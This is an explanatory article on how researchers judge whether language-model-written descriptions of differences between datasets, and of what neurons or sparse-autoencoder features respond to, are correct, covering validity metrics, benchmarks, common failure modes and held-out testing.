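# How to tell whether machine-written descriptions of datasets and neurons are correct

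## What the systems write and what it means for a description to be correct

Automatic description of data uses a language model to state in plain English how one collection of texts or images differs from another. The collections can be almost anything, such as reviews of two products, speeches by two presidents, or the inputs on which a classifier fails and those on which it succeeds. Researchers used to make such comparisons by reading the samples or by using statistical tools to list the words more common on one side. But reading thousands of samples is slow, and someone still has to guess what the listed words have in common. Since 2022 researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have built systems that write the description in full sentences. Others use much the same method to describe what kind of input makes a given unit in a neural network respond. A fluent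 description can sound right and still be wrong, and someone who has not read the data has no easy way to tell.

The running example comes from *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023). Zhong, Zhang and colleagues gave their system customer reviews of Air Canada and of its low-price subsidiary to find out how passengers' concerns differ. One output was that reviews of the subsidiary more often "mentions lack of legroom". The grammar is off because the quoted part is a predicate, a phrase that is true or false of a single sample, here one review. The full claim, that the predicate is true more often in one collection than in the other, is a hypothesis. It can be correct even if most reviews of the subsidiary don't mention legroom.

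### A proposer and a verifier

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic design, which uses two models. A proposer reads a few samples from each collection and writes candidate hypotheses. A verifier then checks each candidate on many more samples, and the system outputs the candidates that score best on this check.

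Splitting the work between a proposer and a verifier got around a limit on how much text the proposer could take in at once. The proposer was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose limit, called its context window, was 2,048 tokens (word pieces). That left room for five samples from each collection. Ten texts can differ in many accidental ways, and the proposer sometimes based a hypothesis on one of them. Zhong and colleagues observed completely unrelated hypotheses and "rants" about a single sample. The verifier, a smaller question-answering model called UnifiedQA, had a much easier task. It read one text from each collection and answered whether the first was, for example, "more positive" than the second. Because each question involved only two texts, the context window didn't limit how many texts the whole check could cover. The system generated 60 candidates, tested each on 400 random pairs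 and kept the best five.

The way the 2022 system chose samples made checking even more necessary. Two collections often overlap, so random samples may not show the difference clearly. The system therefore trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and drew some of the proposer's samples from the texts the classifier labeled with the most confidence. These samples make a difference easier to find but also exaggerate it, so only the later check on random pairs can show how common the pattern is.

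Context windows have grown a great deal since then, but newer systems still use the two-stage design that short windows made necessary. In the 2023 system, the proposer could read a couple of dozen samples from corpora that averaged about 17,000. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applied the design to images, giving the proposer 20 images from each set and the checker the full sets. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, still named context windows, along with weak reasoning over many examples, as an obstacle to simply showing a model the data. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses the two stages to compare texts from two language models. It prompts one model for differences, then has a separate model score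 unseen texts one at a time without being told which model wrote them. A longer window lets the proposer make a better-informed guess about frequencies, but someone or something still has to count to check it.

Most of the people involved know each other. The 2022 and 2023 text systems came from the Berkeley groups of Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, and Ruiqi Zhong was first author on both. Lisa Dunlap, also at Berkeley, led the work on images with co-authors there and at Stanford. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), by an all-Berkeley team, then examined differences between the answers of two chatbots. Rajiv Movva and Emma Pierson are at Berkeley too, and their co-authors are at Cornell. Steinhardt also co-founded Transluce, a separate non-profit research lab, with Sarah Schwettmann and is its chief executive alongside his Berkeley post, according to *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob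 Steinhardt*, a mentor page from MATS, an AI safety training programme.

### From a phrase to a number

The 2023 definition of correctness starts with T(h,x), the certainty, between 0 and 1, that a predicate h is true of a single text sample x. If h is about mentioning family, T is close to 1 for "My daughter loves me" and close to 0 for "I'm going to school". To estimate T, Zhong and colleagues asked three crowdworkers how certain they were that h was true of x, converted the answers to numbers (1 for "Certainly Yes", 0.75 for "Likely Yes", and so on down to 0) and averaged them.

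"True" here means true in the judgement of ordinary readers. This usually causes no problems, but a predicate that looks clear can be vague when applied to an actual text. For example, it is unclear whether "I woke up this morning" satisfies "mentions people", because the text mentions only the speaker and the predicate is plural. "Is offensive" is a harder case, because readers from different backgrounds disagree about what the phrase means.

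Validity, V, is a subtraction:

V(h) = (mean of T(h,x) over corpus A) − (mean of T(h,x) over corpus B)

Suppose corpus A holds 100 reviews of the low-price subsidiary, corpus B holds 100 reviews of the parent airline, and every answer is yes or no. If 30 reviews in A and 14 in B mention lack of legroom, then V = 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16, which is also the value human raters gave the real predicate. V runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference. A value of 0.16 is modest, since 70 of the 100 reviews in A do not mention lack of legroom, and 14 of the 44 reviews that do are from B. V also does not measure how common the complaint is, which would affect how an airline responds. It is 0.16 when 16 reviews in A and none in B mention the complaint, and also when 100 in A and 84 in B do.

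The 2022 paper used another measure, classification accuracy or CA. Draw one text at random from each collection, x₁ from the one that the hypothesis is about and x₀ from the other. Let h(x₁,x₀) be 1 if people consider x₁ to fit the description more than x₀ does, and 0 otherwise. CA(h) is the average of h(x₁,x₀) over all such pairs. Ties need a rule. The 2022 verifier answered the question in both orders, and a pair counted as one half if the two answers cancelled out. With that rule and a yes-or-no predicate, the two measures carry the same information:

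CA = (1 + V) / 2

In the legroom example, 25.8% of pairs have a complaint on the A side only and 64.4% are ties, so CA = 0.258 + 0.322 = 0.58, compared with 0.5 by chance. This sounds weaker than "V = 0.16", although both describe the same finding.

The pairwise form also allows comparisons. "Is longer in sentence length" only makes sense when applied to two texts, so it has a CA but no V. Pairs are also useful whenever a checker gives graded scores instead of yes or no. The final version of the image system ranks its candidates by AUROC, which is the chance that a random image from A scores higher than a random image from B. This is the same idea as the 2022 one, under an older statistical name.

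Human answers are expensive, so the system uses a stand-in for V called machine-estimated validity, or V′. It is the same subtraction with the verifier's answers in place of the crowdworkers'. Zhong and colleagues computed V′ on the exploration split, the half of the data that the system may search, and V on a sample of the validation split, the half kept back. For the legroom predicate, V′ was 0.38, which has the same sign as V but is more than twice as large.

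### Describing a neuron is the same task

A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for each token of a text. Zhong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that asking what triggers a neuron means comparing the inputs that activate it with other inputs, and looking for a predicate that is true more often of the activating inputs. Their example was "is military-related".

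In practice, people often skip half of this. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the usual recipe, which is to collect the text fragments that activate a neuron most strongly, show them to a language model (the explainer) and ask what concept they share. In this basic form, the explainer reads no second collection, so nothing in its input shows whether its description also fits thousands of texts that don't activate the neuron.

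Another problem is that many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Much recent work therefore describes the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as a few active parts that are easier to interpret. Movva and colleagues use such features to describe datasets. They train the autoencoder on numerical summaries of texts, such as news headlines, and select features that predict an outcome, such as clicks. A language model then describes what strongly activating headlines have that weakly activating ones lack. The researchers found, for example, that headlines mentioning "being surprised or shocked" attract more clicks.

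There are two claims packed into that result. The feature predicts clicks, and the words describe the feature. For the second claim Movva and colleagues use precision, how often the feature is active when the described concept is present, and recall, how often the concept is present when the feature is active. They also prove a link between the two claims. Take the gap in average outcome between texts with the feature and texts without it, for an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The same gap, computed with the description in place of the feature, can differ from it by at most

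(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two probabilities of absence)

where the probabilities are that a text lacks the feature and that it lacks the concept. Features and concepts are mostly rare, so the bottom of the fraction is near 1. With precision 0.8 and recall 0.9, the two gaps differ by at most about 0.2. If the feature separates outcomes by 0.3, the description must separate them by at least 0.1 or so. If the feature separates them by 0.15, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the description needs its own test.

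### True, relevant, new, causal

V, CA and their machine versions all test whether a description is true of the data. Users also want other things from a description, which are easy to confuse with truth but need separate tests.

One is relevance, whether the description answers the user's question. Suppose corpus A holds essays with high marks, corpus B holds essays with low marks, and the user wants to know which writing style earns high marks. The description "achieves higher scores" is true of the essays in A and false of those in B because the essays were sorted by mark, so V = 1, the maximum. But it does not answer the user's question, because it does not mention style. Zhong and colleagues had raters give 2 points to a relevant description ("write in first person"), 1 to an indirectly relevant one ("use the word 'I'") and 0 to an irrelevant one ("argue for abortion"). Relevance depends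 on the goal as well as the data. The legroom finding would be irrelevant to someone comparing the prose style of two airlines' customers, though its V would still be 0.16.

Descriptions can also be judged by whether people learn anything from them. The same team rated novelty (how hard the description would be to think of without looking at the data) and significance (how much it helps to know it). Saying that negative airline reviews "contain more negative language" scores 0 for novelty, while saying that they mention a language barrier with the crew scores 2. For a retailer, a complaint that the wrench is missing from the box is significant because the retailer can fix the problem. Dunlap and colleagues replace some of this judgement with a measurement by testing whether a difference between two chatbots' answers predicts which answer users prefer. They give frequent use of the letter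 "e" as an example of a difference that would probably fail this test.

Raters score relevance, novelty and significance on the assumption that the description is true. Zhong and colleagues note that "something can travel faster than light" would rate as meaningful, however implausible. This is a sensible way to keep the scores separate, but a false description can get full marks on all three. Readers are also least able to check novel descriptions against what they already know.

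Last, a true difference need not be the cause of anything. In the 2023 study, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did. Family may matter more to women's happiness, or women may mention other people of every kind more often, family included. V is the same in both cases. The legroom result is ambiguous in the same way. The subsidiary may have tighter seats, or its passengers may be quicker to complain about seats, and the reviews alone are not enough to tell which.

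### Plausible and wrong

Descriptions that sound right tend to go wrong in a handful of ways, and V catches some of these much better than others.

A description can be too broad. In the example of the 200 reviews, if 30 other reviews in each corpus complain about something besides legroom, "complains about the flight" is true of 60 reviews in A and 44 in B. Its V is 0.16, the same as for "mentions lack of legroom", even though legroom accounts for the whole difference between the corpora. Broadening a predicate does not lower V as long as the extra texts come equally from both corpora.

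Descriptions of features also tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automatic pipelines systematically produce descriptions with high recall and low precision, and gives a hypothetical example. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the dataset, the explainer will probably write "Tom", and the check will give that description a perfect score because the data contain no counterexample. In an informal test on a subset of features, about half of the descriptions were essentially perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives real examples. One existing description was roughly "web development instructions", but the feature responded to material on the programming language Dart. Another was "third-person singular verbs", which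 covers the actual trigger, the word "Hates" in film titles, but is still badly wrong.

A description can also be too narrow. If 12 reviews in A and 4 in B complain of knees pressed against the seat in front, that predicate has V = 0.08, and it is true but misses most of the pattern. A narrow predicate gets a lower V because it leaves part of the difference uncounted. Dunlap and colleagues compare two sets of photographs of dining tables, where "birthday party" is a valid difference but "people posing for a picture" separates the sets better.

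A wrong description is harder to catch when it correlates with the right one. In the 2022 tests, one collection consisted of texts about situations where people need shelter, and the system's description was "is about earthquake". If most of the people in those texts have been through an earthquake, the two predicates are true of nearly the same texts and get nearly the same V. More samples of the same kind will not separate them, but a text about people who need shelter after a flood would. Human checkers can make the same substitution, so Zhong and colleagues warned their crowdworkers that "Really love the flight!!" does not mention a good breakfast on board.

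Finally, some descriptions make sense for a whole corpus but not for a single sample. When the 2023 system compared popular entries in an online slang dictionary with other entries, it produced "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms". A single entry either includes slang or does not, and the description doesn't say what it should be compared with, so T(h,x) is undefined. The fix was to detect comparative words automatically and have GPT-3 rewrite the phrase as "includes slang or colloquial terms".

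A filter for comparatives misses other cases. For reviews of American Airlines and Delta, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Suppose that 20 of every 100 reviews of each airline complain about the staff. Then "mentions staff being unfriendly and unhelpful" has V = 0, because the airlines do not differ. But the proposer's version, read literally, can be true only of American's reviews, so it has V = 0.20, entirely because it names the airline. Newer systems write longer predicates, which leaves more room for such problems. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists, from a comparison with GPT-5, a description of responses that offer further help, "often as a concluding line". A single response can end with such an offer but cannot do so often, so a verifier with only that response to read has to decide how to interpret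 "often".

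## Tests against differences whose answer is known

People who use these systems on new data usually do not know the right answer, so researchers test the systems on data where the answer is known. They take two collections already sorted by a known property, or build two that differ in a property they choose, and check whether the system names that property. The answer they treat as correct is called the reference description.

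Such a test measures how often a system succeeds, which gives some idea of how far to trust it on other data. The result can depend heavily on how strictly someone judges whether two phrases mean the same thing. In one test below, the same system scores 27% under a strict comparison and 53% under a looser one.

### Fifty-four classification tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested their 2022 system on 54 text classification datasets. Each dataset divides texts into two classes, for example by topic, grammaticality or stance on a political question, and includes at least one human description of the positive class (2.2 on average). The system had to describe how the positive class differs from the negative one.

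The team first compared outputs and references with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. The best version of the system scored 0.930 and the worst 0.899, a small gap considering that the worst version's descriptions were mostly unrelated to the references. The authors therefore graded the outputs by hand. They read five outputs from each of five versions on every task, 1,350 in all, without knowing which version had written which. They used four grades:

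- A: mostly the same meaning, such as "is related to sports" for "is about sports"
- B: close but different, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports"
- C: highly correlated but different in meaning, as with an earthquake and people needing shelter
- D: unrelated

Each task counts once, with the best grade among its five outputs.

| Version of the system | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
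| Large proposer, fine-tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Smaller proposer, fine-tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Smaller proposer, not fine-tuned, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Smaller proposer, not fine-tuned, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 |
| Fixed list of phrases, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 |

The paper's main result is that its best version got an A or B on 41 of 54 tasks (76%). Only 31 tasks (57%) had an output with the same meaning as a reference. Some B grades are harmless, such as the one for "is about science" when the reference was "is about math or science". Others are generous, such as the one for "is about learning something new" when the reference was "contains a definition", which few readers could guess from that output.

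Taking the best of five outputs also raises the figure. If only the top-ranked output counts, 13 tasks (24%) get an A. If the top two count, the number doubles to 26, so the right answer was often in second place. The authors could pick it out because they had the reference answer, which a user with new data would not have.

Using a verifier to rank the proposer's candidates made a large difference. The smaller proposer, without fine-tuning, got an A or B on 4 of 54 tasks without the verifier and on 17 with it. The gain came entirely from choosing better among the same proposer's candidates. Zhong and colleagues did not have the resources to measure the verifier's effect systematically for the fine-tuned proposers.

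The last row of the table is a control for memorization, a version that could only propose phrases the team had written to train the proposer. It got an A or B on only 10 tasks, so memorized phrases can't explain the results of the fine-tuned versions. But it got a C on 21 tasks, more than any other version. A few hundred ready-made phrases and a verifier were enough to find a description at least highly correlated with the right answer in 31 of 54 tasks. Because correlated descriptions are easy to find, a good verifier score is weak evidence that a description is the right one.

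### A relevant difference beside a distractor

Two real corpora usually differ in several ways, and the user cares about only some of them. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues built the SynD5 benchmark to test whether a system finds the difference the user asked for.

GPT-4 and Claude wrote about 54,000 texts for it, each with a random topic, genre and language. One prompt asked for a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. Each problem uses two of these three dimensions. The user's goal names one, and the other is a distractor. Suppose the goal is to find how two corpora, A and B, differ in topic, and the distractor is language. Every text in A is in English and every text in B is in French. Depending on the problem, 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts in A are about sports, and the same share of B is about art. The reference answer is "is sports-related". The distractor, "is in English",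 has a validity V of 1, which the reference can equal but not exceed. A system that looks only for the most valid difference will therefore tend to give the wrong answer.

The benchmark has 300 such problems, with 10 texts in each corpus. The system gives one answer per problem, either the candidate with the highest machine-estimated validity or, in versions without a verifier, a random candidate. Claude-v1.3, an early model from Anthropic, then judges whether the answer and the reference are similar in meaning and replies "yes", "related" or "no". Only "yes" counts as correct. To see how much depended on this choice, the team repeated the scoring with an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the judge, and again with "related" answers counted as correct. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the results in percent were:

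| Version | Claude, "yes" only | text-davinci-003, "yes" only | Claude, "yes" or "related" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and verifier | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Verifier, no goal | 15 | 9 | 43 |
| Goal, no verifier | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Neither | 5 | 2 | 24 |

In the main scoring, adding a verifier raises the score from 8% to 27%, and adding the goal raises it from 15% to 27%. The best version still fails on almost three in four problems.

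Some of those failures depend on how a correct answer is defined. One worked example in the judge's instructions labels "has a topic of the sports" and "has a topic of sports team recruiting new members" as merely related. The planted topics were often about as specific as the second. A system that answered "is about sports" could therefore be marked wrong even though it had ignored the distractor and found a true difference. About a quarter of the best version's answers were labeled "related". They would be good enough for a researcher looking for leads, but not for an engineer who wants to filter out exactly the texts that make the difference.

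The four versions rank in almost the same order under all three ways of scoring. The exception is that when related answers count, the goal makes no difference without a verifier. The scores are therefore useful for comparing versions under the same judge, but much less useful for comparing papers that used different judges.

The choice of data affects scores as much as the choice of judge. Zhong and colleagues also made a version of the benchmark from *New York Times* articles, labelled by topic and by place. GPT-4 with the goal and a verifier scored 55% on the articles, twice its score on the generated texts, perhaps because labels like "politics" and "arts" are broad and easy to match. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 61% on the articles and 27% on the generated texts, so GPT-4 showed no advantage on either version. All these figures are for models from 2023.

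### Pairs of image sets

Dunlap and colleagues built a similar test, VisDiffBench, for their image system, VisDiff. It has 187 pairs of image sets. In 37 of them, one set consists of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and the other shows the same kinds of objects with one change, for example as cartoons or at dusk. For the other 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that differ in one point, and the researchers took the top 100 Bing results for each sentence. An easy pair compares dogs playing in a park with cats playing in a park, a medium pair compares SUVs with sedans on the road, and a hard pair compares people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there.

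GPT-4 also scored each output, giving 1 for a perfect match with the reference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On a sample of 200 outputs, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the average score of four human annotators. This is good evidence that GPT-4 ranked outputs much as people do, but not that it was equally strict, because scores that are consistently too high can still correlate well with people's scores.

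On the hard pairs, VisDiff scored 61% with its top output and 80% with the best of its top five. On the easy pairs it scored 88% and 99%. These scores are averages that include partial matches, so VisDiff may have fully solved fewer than 61% of the hard pairs. For example, 40 perfect matches and 42 partial ones out of 100 would give the same score. GPT-4 also had a third role, which was to propose VisDiff's candidate differences. A model may recover distinctions that it thought up itself more easily than ones that a person would draw.

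The pairs are also much cleaner than real data, since nearly every image in a set is supposed to fit the reference. Dunlap and colleagues tested how much this helps by swapping images between the two sets in each of 50 hard pairs. On their scale, 100% purity means no swapping and 0% means the two sets are evenly mixed. At 40% purity, the reference fits about 70% of one set and 30% of the other, so V = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The top-1 score fell by a fairly small amount, from 63% with no swapping to 49% at 40% purity.

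Yet a V of 0.40 would be a very strong result on real data. For the five real discoveries that Zhong and colleagues described in most detail in 2023, human raters' judgments gave a V between 0.08 and 0.16. Many real differences therefore lie between 0% and 40% purity. Over that range, VisDiff's score has to fall from 49% to close to zero, which is the correct score when there is no difference to find. SynD5 has the same limitation, since at least 60% of the texts in corpus A have the planted property.

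### Comparing phrases and comparing samples

A judge who sees only two phrases can't tell how much a slight mismatch between them matters. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a score based only on which samples each phrase picks out. Their method sorts a dataset into clusters (or fits other statistical models to it) and defines each cluster by a predicate. They tested it on texts that already had topic labels, and paired each predicate with a reference so that the samples they picked out overlapped as much as possible.

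GPT-4 then scored the wording of each pair as similar (1), related (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The score based on samples is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (samples where both predicates are true) / (samples where the reference is true + samples where the new predicate is true)

The score is 1 if both predicates are true of exactly the same samples and 0 if they have no samples in common. The table below shows six results for DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. Each percentage is the share of all entries that the predicate is true of.

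| Reference | Predicate found | Wording | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| school (6%) | schools (7%) | 1 | 0.97 |
| athlete (7%) | sports (7%) | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| politics (6%) | a political figure (6%) | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| plant (7%) | a specific species of plant or animal (14%) | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| book (8%) | literary works (7%) | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| artist (7%) | music (12%) | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Zhong and colleagues print ten such pairs, and eight of them get 0.5 for wording. Those eight have F1 scores from 0.37 to 0.98, so pairs with the same wording score can differ widely in F1. The number of entries each description covers helps to explain the errors. "A specific species of plant or animal" covers twice as many entries as "plant". If it includes all the plants, its recall is 1 and its precision 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67, almost exactly the reported figure, so the description is simply too broad. For "music"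 and "artist", an F1 of 0.37 means that the two overlap on about 3.5% of all entries. That is half of the artists but less than a third of the entries about music, so "music" is both too broad and too narrow.

F1 can also overrate a description. "Sports" gets 0.98 as a description of "athlete" because almost every sports entry in this dataset is about an athlete. In a newspaper, "sports" would also cover matches, stadiums and transfer fees. Like V, F1 can't distinguish between two predicates that are true of the same samples in the dataset. The wording score does reflect the difference between "sports" and "athlete", but it doesn't reflect how badly "music" fits "artist". A description that scores well on both F1 and wording is much more likely to be correct than one that scores well on only one of them.

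The two scores also differ on average. As a baseline, Zhong and colleagues gave a language model samples from the dataset and asked for predicates. Over five datasets, the baseline scored 0.45 for wording and 0.27 for F1, while the full method scored 0.57 and 0.64. The baseline was only a little worse on wording but much worse on F1, because its phrases sounded roughly right but picked out the wrong texts. F1 depends on a verifier, here the small model Flan-T5, to decide which texts fit each phrase, so some low scores may be due to the verifier's mistakes, possibly including the 0.64 for "literary works" and "book".

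Movva and colleagues used both scores in 2025 to test their sparse-autoencoder method, HypotheSAEs, on a harder problem. They took Wikipedia articles and legislative bills that people had labelled with detailed topics, and gave each text a 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common topics and a 0 otherwise. HypotheSAEs had to identify the five topics from only the texts and these 1s and 0s. On Wikipedia it scored 0.58 for F1 and 0.70 for wording, and on the bills 0.67 and 0.78. With fifteen Wikipedia topics instead of five, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.61.

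In the five-topic Wikipedia test, the system recovered two topics exactly and came close on the others. For example, it described a topic about roads in the American Northeast as New York State highways, and it left out that a topic about battles covered only those since 1800.

Movva and colleagues also ran the 2024 Berkeley method on these problems. It got F1 scores of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.32, whereas its developers reported 0.64 for clustering. The tasks are different, so both results can be right, but a score on one benchmark is clearly a poor guide to the score on another. With fifteen topics, the Berkeley method's descriptions together still predicted the labels fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, where chance is 0.5. The descriptions were informative about the label but matched few of the references, which would be a partial success for someone who only wanted to predict the label.

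More recent work uses stronger judges. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares film descriptions from different genres and chatbot answers written in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the labels of the top five features matched the known difference, giving half a point for a related label. The average scores were 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. Some matches are indirect. One of the top features for an "organized" tone was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content", which most people would have to interpret to connect it to tone.

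The same paper also tests a much rarer pattern. The researchers mixed ten generated texts into 990 ordinary ones. The generated texts combined unrelated properties, such as Croatian and lots of emojis, or baseball rules and slang. The feature-based method found these combinations. A language model that read all thousand texts at once found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts. People are more likely to need help finding a pattern in 1% of the data than a difference that runs through every sample.

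### Artificial neurons with a known function

Known answers are harder to find for neurons, because nobody can say for certain what a neuron in a real model responds to. Researchers therefore build artificial units that follow a rule they choose. An early test, in OpenAI's 2023 study of neuron descriptions by Steven Bills and colleagues, used only 19 such "neuron puzzles". *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions.

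Most of these functions transform numbers or strings of letters, but 200 of them imitate neurons. Each of these takes a word and uses a language model called Vicuna to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the word is associated with a hidden concept, such as road transport. Sixty of the 200 respond to either of two concepts, as many real neurons do. To check that the functions work as intended, Schwettmann and colleagues had people list words for the concepts in the single-concept functions. The functions returned an average of 0.85 for words that matched their concept and 0.08 for words that matched other concepts.

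The model that writes the description can test inputs of its own. When GPT-4 tested words on the road transport unit, the unit returned 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.001 for "airplane". After testing a few more words, GPT-4 correctly described the unit as responding to ground vehicles.

To score a description, Schwettmann and colleagues gave it to another model together with three words, only one of which belonged to the hidden concept. The model had to choose the word that fit the description. They used ten sets of words per function, and random guessing would be right a third of the time. Like F1, this method tests what follows from a description instead of how it is worded. They found it more sensitive than asking a model directly whether two descriptions agree, especially when the difference was small, as between "transportation" and "road transportation".

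However, the result depends on which wrong words are offered. In one example from the paper, the concept is Greek mythology and the words are "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU", so even a description as vague as "ancient history" would lead to the right choice. GPT-4's descriptions of functions on strings scored 0.82 on this kind of test, but when GPT-4 had to write code that reproduced the function's outputs exactly, it scored 0.23. Errors in the code may explain part of the gap, but some of it comes from descriptions that are only roughly right and still lead to the correct choice.

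GPT-4 scored 0.56 on the units that imitate neurons when it had to come up with all its own test words, and 0.89 when it started from a list of ten words, two of them related to the concept. Without the list, its main problem was finding an input that activated the unit. It tended to begin with common words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a unit that responds to arachnids. Across the whole benchmark, the best system failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. A typical mistake was to get the general rule right but miss an exception, such as saying that a function returns a country's capital when it does so only for countries outside Asia.

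All these units follow a rule that fits into a short phrase, because someone wrote the rule that way. A real neuron may not follow any such rule, but an explainer required to produce a phrase will still produce one. A good result on FIND is therefore evidence that an explainer can find a short description when one exists, but not that it will detect when none does.

### Newer benchmarks

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers vary how hard the planted answer is to find. It has 194 datasets, some real and some synthetic. In one synthetic group, students are admitted to college according to a hidden rule, such as having an A in math and at least one publication. Researchers can add irrelevant facts about the students, flip some of the admission decisions at random, or make the rule depend on several properties at once. They can also hide a property in the text. For example,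 a text may hint at which party a voter supports through remarks about a court decision, without naming the party.

The score is the share of planted properties that the system found, multiplied by how accurately, on average, it described the effects of the ones it found, as judged by GPT-4o. The paper calls the first number the feature discovery rate and shortens it to FDR, but it is unrelated to the false discovery rate. A system that finds two of four properties, and describes one effect correctly and the other only half correctly, scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The best system scored 93.8% on the simplest problems and 38.8% on the hardest. The four models in the study included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, so these figures don't show what the leading models of 2026 can do. The drop is still informative because the models and the kind of data were the same.

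This score measures recall, so false hypotheses don't lower it. If the system in the example had also proposed ten false rules, it would still get 0.375. The 2022 and VisDiffBench tests have the same weakness because they took the best of five outputs. A user would get the false rules too, so a high recall score alone doesn't show that a system's output is trustworthy.

Scores were also low in DiscoveryBench, where a system has to recover findings from data tables and a language model judges how well its answers match them. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites 33.7 as the best final score in a comparison published in 2025. DiscoveryBench uses tables of variables rather than free text, so the result applies only loosely to the systems described here.

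Two benchmarks from October 2026 try to fix the remaining problems, one with artificial data and the other with real data. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) argues that comparing outputs with a fixed list of answers isn't enough, because a system can make a valid claim that isn't on the list, or name the right variables but get the direction or size of the effect wrong. It therefore uses artificial data whose full causal mechanism the evaluators know, which gives them a basis for checking claims that aren't on such a list. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) objects that synthetic settings simplify real observations, and takes its 300 tasks from published papers and real datasets instead. This makes the data more realistic, but the benchmark also inherits any mistakes in the published work.

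### When the reference is wrong

Such a mistake turned up in the 2022 test. One of the datasets, SUBJ, was supposed to separate subjective from objective sentences. Several research groups, including one that Zhong was part of, had used it to test whether language models can recognize subjectivity. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review".

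Zhong and colleagues went back to the 2004 paper that introduced the dataset. That paper used 5,000 snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as subjective sentences and 5,000 sentences from IMDb plot summaries as mostly objective ones. The system's descriptions, "is a plot summary of a film" and "is a review of a movie", were therefore more accurate than the accepted label, but both got a D because they didn't resemble the references. They are two of the best version's six D grades. If both counted as correct, its headline result would rise from 76% to 80%.

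A judge who only compares phrases can't discover this kind of error, but measuring the validity of both the output and the reference on the same samples can reveal it. A plot summary may contain a subjective sentence, and a review may contain a plain statement of fact. If "is a plot summary of a film" separates the two classes better than "is objective" does, the reference needs correcting.

Zhong and colleagues made this kind of comparison on ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences. One author read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's five descriptions. Crowdworkers judged how well each description separated the cluster from other text. The system's descriptions averaged 0.80 in classification accuracy, and the author's averaged 0.77. If the author's descriptions had served as references, any system description that differed from them would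 have counted as an error, including the ones that fit the data better.

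## Checks on held-out data and the problem of many hypotheses

Most users have no reference description to compare a hypothesis with, so they have to test it on the texts themselves, and the result can depend on whether the proposer has already read those texts. Suppose a proposer reads five reviews of each airline, and two of the subsidiary's five happen to mention a delayed bag. The proposer may write "mentions delayed baggage". The same ten reviews will support this hypothesis because they include the two that suggested it, but new reviews will support it only if the subsidiary's reviews generally mention delayed bags more often.

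### Choosing the best of sixty

The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues scored 60 hypotheses on 400 random pairs of texts and kept the best five. The pairs came from the same two collections as the proposer's samples, and the team describes no separate data for checking the winners. Choosing hypotheses by their scores makes the winners' scores too high, even if the proposer had read none of the texts used for scoring.

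A useless hypothesis has a true classification accuracy of 0.5. On 400 pairs, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 0.025, so the best of 60 useless hypotheses will score about 0.56 if their errors are independent and no pairs tie. "Mentions lack of legroom", a real difference, has an accuracy of 0.58, so the useless hypothesis could easily rank above it. A second set of 400 pairs would usually separate them, because the useless hypothesis would fall back to about 0.5. Such chance high scores are a serious problem for someone who wants to report the score itself as a finding, but they mattered little in the 2022 benchmark, where people compared the winners with reference descriptions.

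Zhong and colleagues therefore held out half of each corpus as the validation split in their 2023 study. They spent nine months collecting their dataset, OpenD5, which contains 675 real problems without reference answers. The problems include comparing Drake's lyrics with Kanye West's, lies with honest statements in the game Diplomacy, and doctors' notes on patients with and without pneumonia.

The team fine-tuned the verifier on human answers about hypotheses from these same problems, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To prevent this, they trained three versions, each on two thirds of the problems, and always used the version that had not been trained on answers from the problem at hand.

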